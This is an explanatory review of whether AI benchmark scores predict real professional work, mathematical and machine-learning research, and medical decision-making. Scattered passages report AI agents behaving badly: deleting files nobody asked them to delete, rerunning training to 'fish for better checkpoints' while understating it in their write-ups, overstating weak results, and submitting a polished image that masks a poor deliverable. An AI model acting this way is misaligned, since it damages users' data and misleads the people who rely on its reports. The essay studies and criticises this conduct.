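*XpertBench*, from ByteDance, gives partial credit. Its 1,346 tasks come from practitioners and researchers, each of whom could submit at most three. In one task, a credit analyst compares the order books, profit margins and cash flows of two defence companies. Language models drafted the rubrics, and experts revised them and gave each criterion a weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers, using an expert's marks for GPT-5's answer to the same task as a guide.

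Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on a sample of 245 tasks, earning 66.2% of the weighted marks. The share of tasks it completed acceptably could differ, because a report can meet most of its criteria and still contain a mistake that makes it unusable. The AI judge agreed with experts 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, which means 76% agreement if there were no ties.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, based on projects that more than 250 experts had already completed. Many of these projects had taken days or weeks. Programs do most of the grading by comparing the model's files with the expert's. For example, a set of instructions for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would hit something, and otherwise gets marks for the accuracy of the finished surface. There is no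 disagreement between graders to measure, but experts review each task to check that the grading program is neither too strict nor too lenient.

An AI agent passes a task in Agents' Last Exam only if it gets full marks. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the highest pass rate in the paper, 24.0% on the 152 tasks used for testing. It passed none of the 38 hardest tasks.

### Why one model gets such different results

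The figures below are all for Claude Fable 5 and come from Sun and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic's results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Test | What the score counts | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HLE, without tools | Correct answers | 57.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tasks | Average marks | 63.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tasks | Tasks with full marks | 34.3% |
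| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks | Tasks with full marks | 0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% |

Much of the difference comes from how much credit incomplete work gets. On the easiest tasks of Agents' Last Exam, the same deliverables score 63% with partial credit and 34% when only full marks count. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria for a task, but it met all of them only 24.0% of the time, and it completed only 13.4% of the tasks on all eight attempts. An employer who checks and corrects everything might care most about the average share of criteria met, whereas one who wants to leave the model unsupervised would need to know how many tasks it completes every time.

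How clearly the task is set out also matters. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of tests based on professional work, finds that tasks designed by experts have the most precise requirements, while tasks built from a professional's working files are closest to how people delegate in practice. GDPval includes all the necessary context in the request, and GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were shortened. In APEX-Agents, a model may have to find the two relevant files among 166.

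The tests also cover different kinds of work. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the few projects that AI agents completed mostly involved audio, images, writing or collecting data. The agents often failed at projects such as floor plans and games, where they had to look at the result and notice what was wrong. Mazeika and colleagues think models do well on GDPval because many of its tasks, such as writing and web research, are common to many professions.

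Models succeeded about as often on long Remote Labor Index projects as on short ones. This suggests that length doesn't explain why results differ between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, even though the average Remote Labor Index project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. However, the best model completed only about 38 projects, so a moderate effect of length could have gone unnoticed. Work that takes a person longer isn't always harder for models. They finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music well, which a skilled person can do quickly.

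Test makers also choose how difficult their tasks are. The professionals who wrote tasks for APEX-Agents could see how leading models handled a draft and then make it harder. XpertBench kept tasks that were challenging for the models of the time. As with HLE's screening, a low score therefore partly reflects how tasks were selected. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% when *GDPx* came out in November 2026, although models had already passed 75% on APEX-Agents.

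A model's result also depends on the software that runs it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% when it ran in Cursor. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared ways of giving models access to office software, and both models it tested did better when they could type commands than when they had only ready-made tools. The software can affect a model's score much less on closed questions answered without tools.

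### Whether question scores rank models by their work

Models with better question scores can be expected to produce better work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks, and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index, on the assumption that one underlying ability explains much of the difference between models. If models from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.2 all took HLE and GDPval, the two sets of scores would almost certainly rise together.

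No one appears to have published a correlation between HLE or GPQA scores and grades for professional deliverables, and too few current models have comparable scores of both kinds to calculate a useful one. The table compares a few slightly older models.

| Model | HLE | XpertBench | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 55.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 53.4% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 66.2% | – |
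| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 61.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | – | 18.4% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | – | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 58.7% | 18.3% |

The HLE scores come from several testers, and some leave out the questions with images, so differences of a few points may mean nothing.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is exactly reversed. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the formula, when there are no ties, is:

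1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is −0.5 for the five models with an XpertBench score and about 0.7 for the five with an APEX-Agents score. For XpertBench, the differences in rank are −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2. Their squares add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 30)/120 = −0.5.

Neither correlation is reliable. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are one point apart on HLE, and swapping their order would change the first correlation from −0.5 to −0.1. Five models in random order would also produce a correlation of −0.5 or lower more than a fifth of the time. The table therefore can't show that HLE scores are unrelated to the quality of work, but some pairs in it are striking.

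Gemini 3.1 Pro is 21 points ahead of GPT-5 on HLE but almost 4 points behind it on XpertBench. The XpertBench judge was given an expert's marks for GPT-5's answers, so it may have marked GPT-5 differently from the other models. This cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.6 is 7 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on HLE but 11 points ahead on XpertBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 14.1% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam with the same agent software. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by about 15 points on both HLE and the factual questions of AA-Omniscience, but their scores on APEX-Agents were 0.1 points apart.

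Different tests of professional work also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, compared with 15.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. When a question set ranks two models differently from a work test, the questions may therefore not be at fault, because there may be no single ranking of models for professional work.

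Epoch's index also shows that the model with the highest overall score isn't always the best at a particular kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but in software engineering GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), the later GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall but is again weak at software engineering. A company that chose a model to write software by overall score alone would therefore pick a weaker one.

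These reversals are compatible with a very high correlation across all models. The range restriction that affects studies of employees applies here too. Suppose that question scores and work scores have a correlation of 0.95 across every model of the past five years, and that the leading models' question scores vary only a fifth as much. By the formula for range restriction, the correlation among the leading models would be:

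0.95 × 0.2 / √(1 − 0.9025 × 0.96) ≈ 0.52

A question set could distinguish this year's models from 2023 models almost perfectly and still be a mediocre guide for choosing among this year's.

### A good ranking with the wrong level

Even a perfect correlation between HLE scores and automation rates would not show how good the models' work is, because correlation measures whether two scores rise together, not how high either is. If every model's automation rate were exactly a quarter of its HLE score, the correlation would be 1, but a model with 60% on HLE would produce acceptable work for only 15% of clients.

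The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human results for four older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when people accepted 8.3%. The judge was therefore useful for choosing a model, but anyone who used it to decide how much work to delegate to these two would have expected two to three times as many acceptable projects as people found.

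Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's Capabilities Index. One research organisation's tasks are a small sample of professional work, but the result is direct evidence that the available models that score highest on a broad set of tests can fall short in a particular job.

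### How far to trust AI graders

AI graders are most reliable when each decision is narrow. The APEX-Agents judge mostly checks whether a message contains a particular figure or legal point, but judging a Remote Labor Index project may require opening a 3D model in the right software and inspecting it. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge that looked only at the picture would have overrated the submission.

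GDPval also has an experimental AI grader, which agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. This gap may be larger for newer models, because the Remote Labor Index results show that a grader calibrated on older models can score work too highly when newer models make it more polished.

AI graders may also favour work in their own style. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge on APEX-Agents and also came first, one point ahead of GPT-5.2. Vidgen and colleagues found only one case out of 84 in which it had wrongly passed its own work, a rate similar to that for other models. This is some evidence against favouritism, but 84 cases are too few to rule out a bias large enough to explain a one-point lead. On XpertBench, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave itself the lowest score of all 14 models. It may still have graded its own work too generously, but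 not by enough to lift it out of last place.

### Clients, follow-up and responsibility

Even the most realistic of these tests leave out a large part of professional work. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending 47% of their time on core activities such as analysis and drafting. They spent the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. The APEX-Agents tasks cover the core activities. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

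*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can take over whole professions. Sun and colleagues make a bolder claim for Agents' Last Exam, arguing that passing it will show that an agent is ready for sustained work in the profession.

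The test is much closer to professional work than HLE is, but it leaves out some of the judgement that clients pay for. To make automatic grading possible, it excludes open-ended requests, such as designing a game with monsters, in favour of tasks such as reproducing an existing game with particular software, where the finished original serves as a kind of answer key. Reproducing a game takes a lot of technical skill, but someone else has already decided what would be fun to play.

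The lack of follow-up can also make models look worse than they would be in practice. A freelancer whose first draft has the wrong colours can usually fix it after one message from the client, whereas the Remote Labor Index counts a model's faulty final version as a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that professionals could save time and money by trying the model first and doing the task themselves if the results were unsatisfactory, even though the models often lost to the professionals. A model that fails most projects on its own may therefore still be a useful assistant.

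Responsibility is harder to test. In 36 of the 30,720 runs on APEX-Agents, a model deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete. At about one run in 850, these deletions barely affect the scores, but a law firm that lost a client's documents would not judge the model by its average score. A professional who signs off a document may also have to answer for it months later, when a regulator asks how the figures were calculated, and none of these tests covers that.

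## Question scores compared with results in research

In 2026, AI systems began to produce results that researchers had wanted for decades, so we can now ask whether high scores on closed questions came before real discoveries. The answer differs by field. AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, but in machine learning, agents were still failing at ordinary research projects in mid-2026.

### FrontierMath

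FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The questions are still closed-ended. The model submits an answer that a program can check, and nobody grades its reasoning.

On the day FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, or three of the 48 problems, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected many of the problems and dropped seven from Tier 4, leaving 41. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5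 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or 40 of the 41 problems.

Part of this rise comes from the corrections. GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the unrevised test and 72.5% on the revised one (Digital Applied, 2026), so the models of 2025 were probably also better than their scores suggested.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which could have helped its models. The results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* show no sign of this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not have.

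A model can answer a FrontierMath problem correctly without doing what a mathematician would have done. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, describes GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to both as valid but notes that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another problem writer thought that models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had come across the problem in his own research, where he had to prove everything, and had found that the truth was more subtle.

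### AI proofs of open problems

Within a year of Tier 4's release, AI systems had contributed to several research results, which Adamczewski and Bloom list in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. GPT-6 Astra then helped improve a well-known bound on gaps between primes. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

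In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations for many optimisation problems. In November the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of primes, was proved with AI.

This is the best evidence that rising scores on closed questions pointed to research ability. Anyone who predicted from the Tier 4 scores of early 2026 that AI would soon prove new theorems would have been right.

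It is hard to tell from announcements alone how often AI succeeds at such problems. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Companies also rarely disclose how much they spent or how much people helped. Two projects have tried to measure AI's abilities under known conditions.

First Proof uses problems that mathematicians met in their own research and solved with short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing their source, and judged correctness, novelty, exposition and citations. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. These proofs were of the kind a journal would consider, so the result is closer to research than a FrontierMath score is. However,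 mathematicians had already found the problems and knew that they had short solutions.

FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that nobody had solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, many of them obscure. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours.

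In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none. Further attempts with Astra, mostly on larger budgets, brought the total to five and cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

One of the five dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be below any given fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough.

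These rates probably understate what AI could do at the time, because a model might find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Models released later that autumn may do much better.

### Four models on five tests

The table compares four models that attempted the Erdős problems. OpenAI published all the figures except those in the last column, which come from Adamczewski and Bloom. In Terminal-Bench Science, a model carries out scientific tasks by typing commands.

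| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE, with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench Science | Erdős problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 97.6% | 64.6% | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – | 83.0% | 22.4% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 87.8% | 52.6% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 87.8% | 21.4% | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored below both Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), though it was the only one of the four models to solve any of the Erdős problems. Mathematics is HLE's largest subject, so this result counts against using HLE scores as a guide to mathematical research. Astra scored highest on GPQA Diamond, but it led Claude Fable 5 by only 3.4 points, or about seven questions. Its lead over the other models was clearer on FrontierMath.

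Astra solved only two problems, but its lead is unlikely to be luck. In repeated attempts, it solved one six times out of six and the other four times out of four. Another model equally good at these problems would almost certainly have solved at least one.

Even FrontierMath scores give little idea of how much research a model can do. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 Tier 4 problems but none of the 68 Erdős problems. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 have the same Tier 4 score and nearly the same HLE score, but 5.1 did more than twice as well on Terminal-Bench Science.

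### The Fields medallists' objection

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including himself. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared in September, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

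The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insight, because nobody could find one without developing new methods. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the work until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, mathematics will gain true statements but no new ideas.

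Proving a theorem, like getting a high exam score, is good evidence of understanding in a person, but it may not be in a system that works differently.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the objection will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one mathematician to absorb fully. It may similarly take a group of people to work out what an AI proof means.

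The solution to Erdős's problem about sums gives some support to both sides. Bloom could follow the proof, and it made more sense to him when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The AI's work therefore contained an idea that a person could develop, but Bloom, not the AI, developed it. Adamczewski and Bloom also say mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions.

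How much this matters depends on why someone wants the theorem. An engineer who only needs to know whether a statement is true can use a proof that nobody has explained. A mathematics department usually expects the researchers it hires to explain results, train students and choose what to study next.

The tests in the table also don't include choosing what to study. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out the statements of the crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them.

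### Machine learning

Machine learning has had no equivalent of the autumn's theorems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

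Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and some of the directions they proposed closely matched the original authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They also used less than half their budget for model use and exceeded the limits on paper length.

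The agents had been warned of their failure by other AI systems, which Kirgis and colleagues had told them to use as reviewers. These reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human authors and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach. No human researchers tried the same questions in six days, and many would presumably have failed, since the original authors had worked on them for months. Still, a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same faults.

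Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one of three by the system AI Scientist-v2 that scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. These acceptances are weak evidence against the results above, because acceptance depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A company can also submit many papers and report only the ones that get in.

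Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested research ability without needing reviewers. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a model, and compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

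GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method was much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both write-ups claimed more than the agents had achieved. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result, which makes a useless method look good. If chance variation in scores follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its report. A researcher who delegated a project to either agent would have had to check all of the agent's work.

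The human method was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither model fully matched it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without citing its source. So the method was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and 83% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a model can score highly on both tests and still do poorly in machine learning research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, similarly judged in June that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. But in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

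### The natural sciences

In the natural sciences, most of the evidence comes from harder tests rather than discoveries. OpenAI's FrontierScience has one set of short-answer questions in the style of science olympiads and another of research-style tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the short-answer questions, but that score does not measure how well it would do on the research tasks.

CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 32.3, just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 30.57, according to The Aggregate Digest. A model can therefore answer nearly all of GPQA's graduate-level questions and still fail most problems from physics research. Both tests use questions with fixed answers, so the gap is due more to the difficulty of the problems than to their format.

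The gains from one model to the next are also uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored almost three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench Science, but led by only 0.4 to 4.8 points on three biology and medicinal chemistry tests that OpenAI reports. Its lead on GPQA Diamond was 1.4 points, and no one could have predicted from that which kind of scientific work would improve.

The best-known claim of an AI discovery in biology is in dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate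 copying, and the company said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

This dispute is about who found the system first and how much people guided the search. Neither question comes up in an exam, where the answer is already known and the model works alone. Biologists also need laboratory experiments to establish what an enzyme does, and these take much longer than checking a proof by computer.

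### Whether automatic checking explains the difference

Many researchers attribute the uneven progress to differences in how easily results can be checked. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, contrast tasks where success is easy to verify with open-ended research, where it often takes a long time to tell whether an approach has worked. In November they and Rishi Bommasani wrote that the gap between the two was growing. If a program can mark the answers, developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems, and an agent can keep trying until its work passes.

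Mathematics, where Lean can check proofs exactly, has seen the most striking results. Within machine learning, AI does best where there is a number to improve. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made a piece of code for graphics chips run over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". By contrast, a person came up with Muon, a training method that cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. But Muon dates from October 2024, when AI systems were far weaker, so it does not show that today's models could not produce such an idea.

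The explanation does not account for Owen and Bye's task, which also had a number to improve but which the agents still failed. Perhaps the quality of the check matters. Lean rejects a false proof however many times it is submitted, but a useless training method can look successful if an agent reruns it often enough. Each training run also takes a lot of computing, so an agent gets fewer chances to learn from failure.

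The agents in the failed NeurIPS projects had dozens of reviews that correctly identified the projects' faults, but they did not respond well to the criticism. A lack of feedback alone therefore does not easily explain the failures. Better automatic reviewers might not have helped those agents, although developers could use such reviewers in training to teach later models how to respond.

First Proof is evidence to the contrary. Its referees read proofs in ordinary prose and judged their novelty and exposition, yet AI systems wrote passing proofs for most of the problems. Training on answers that programs can check may therefore also improve work that programs can't check. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof is either right or wrong even when a person has to check it.

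Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents the same research question twice, once with a program that scores each attempt and once without. If checking is what matters, agents should do much better with the program.

Whether question answering measures research competence matters for judging how much of research AI could take over. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that speeding up one part of a process helps less than people expect. If AI did half of a project's work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, the project would take 50.5% of the original time, making it only about twice as fast.

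### What the order of events can show

In mathematics, scores on the test rose before the discoveries came, but this order alone does not show that the test measures research ability. Models improved on nearly every AI test in 2025. A test of an unrelated skill, such as writing limericks, would also have seemed to predict the theorems of 2026 if its scores had risen at the right time.

The simplest explanation is that better training improved both question scores and research results. Suppose that training quality has a correlation of 0.9 with each, and that nothing else connects them. Scores and results will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if answering the questions has nothing in common with research.

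A shared cause may be enough for forecasting, because scores will keep predicting discoveries as long as the same improvements raise both. The connection would weaken if a company trained a model specifically for the kind of question on the test, because the score could then rise without any change in research ability.

A stricter check is whether a test predicts which of several current models will get research results. FrontierMath passed this check once, when the model with the highest Tier 4 score was the only one of five to solve any Erdős problems. A random guess would have had a one-in-five chance of picking that model, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. Tier 4 can do little to confirm it with later models, because GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the tier's 41 problems.

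## Trials in which people use high-scoring models for medical decisions

In randomised trials, researchers have given patients and doctors models that pass medical licensing exams, and compared their decisions with those of people who had no model. These trials directly test whether a high score leads to better decisions. Several found little or no improvement, even when the model did very well on its own.

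### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind with the general public. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

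Three groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which were widely used that year. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

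The models were much weaker at choosing an action. On their own they were right 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People using the models were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. The models' own limits may partly explain the lack of benefit here, but they are a less likely explanation for the result on conditions.

The participants were not ill, and received £2.25 each. Real patients might try harder, or might be too frightened to describe their symptoms well. The scoring may also have favoured the models, because an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right.

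### Where the information went missing

Accuracy fell in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, about 26 percentage points below their average on the full scenarios. The participants then left many of these correct suggestions out of their answers, which lowered accuracy by at least another 34 points.

Users were partly responsible for the first loss. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message left out important facts in 16 of them. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on an unimportant term in the message, and they could respond very differently to similar descriptions. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in almost the same way, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room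 while the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care. The second user had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

The second loss happened because users could not tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

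A doctor would normally prevent much of the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's own account and a usable description of the case. It cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. In an exam question, someone has already turned the patient's account into a usable description.

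### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether models' scores on exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on licensing exams, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' success in the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

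If the questions were spread evenly, each scenario had about 24, and a score of 80% on 24 questions has a margin of error of about 16 points. That much noise would hide a weak relationship in this comparison. Three models are also too few to show whether people generally do better with higher-scoring models.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results in each scenario were unrelated to people's results. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. HealthBench, which grades a single reply, also cannot show whether a person would act on that reply.

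### Doctors with and without a model

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they should lose less information. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in late 2023 that gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps.

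Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The cases had never been public, so the model could not have memorised them. But the researchers had refined its prompt beforehand, and the marking gave no credit for evidence a doctor left out. A model can write out every relevant finding in seconds, whereas a doctor with an hour for six cases may skip the obvious ones. GPT-4 may therefore have scored higher without being much better at finding the diagnosis.

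A model can also be more accurate than a doctor without helping much. Suppose that a doctor is right in 75% of cases and a model in 90%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The model will be right and the doctor wrong in 22.5% of cases (0.25 × 0.9), and the reverse will be true in 7.5% (0.75 × 0.1). What the doctor gains depends on how often she changes her mind in each situation:

- If she gives way 30% of the time in both, she gains 0.3 × (22.5 − 7.5) = 4.5 points.
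- If she accepts good advice 20% of the time and bad advice 60% of the time, she gains 0.2 × 22.5 − 0.6 × 7.5 = 0 points.
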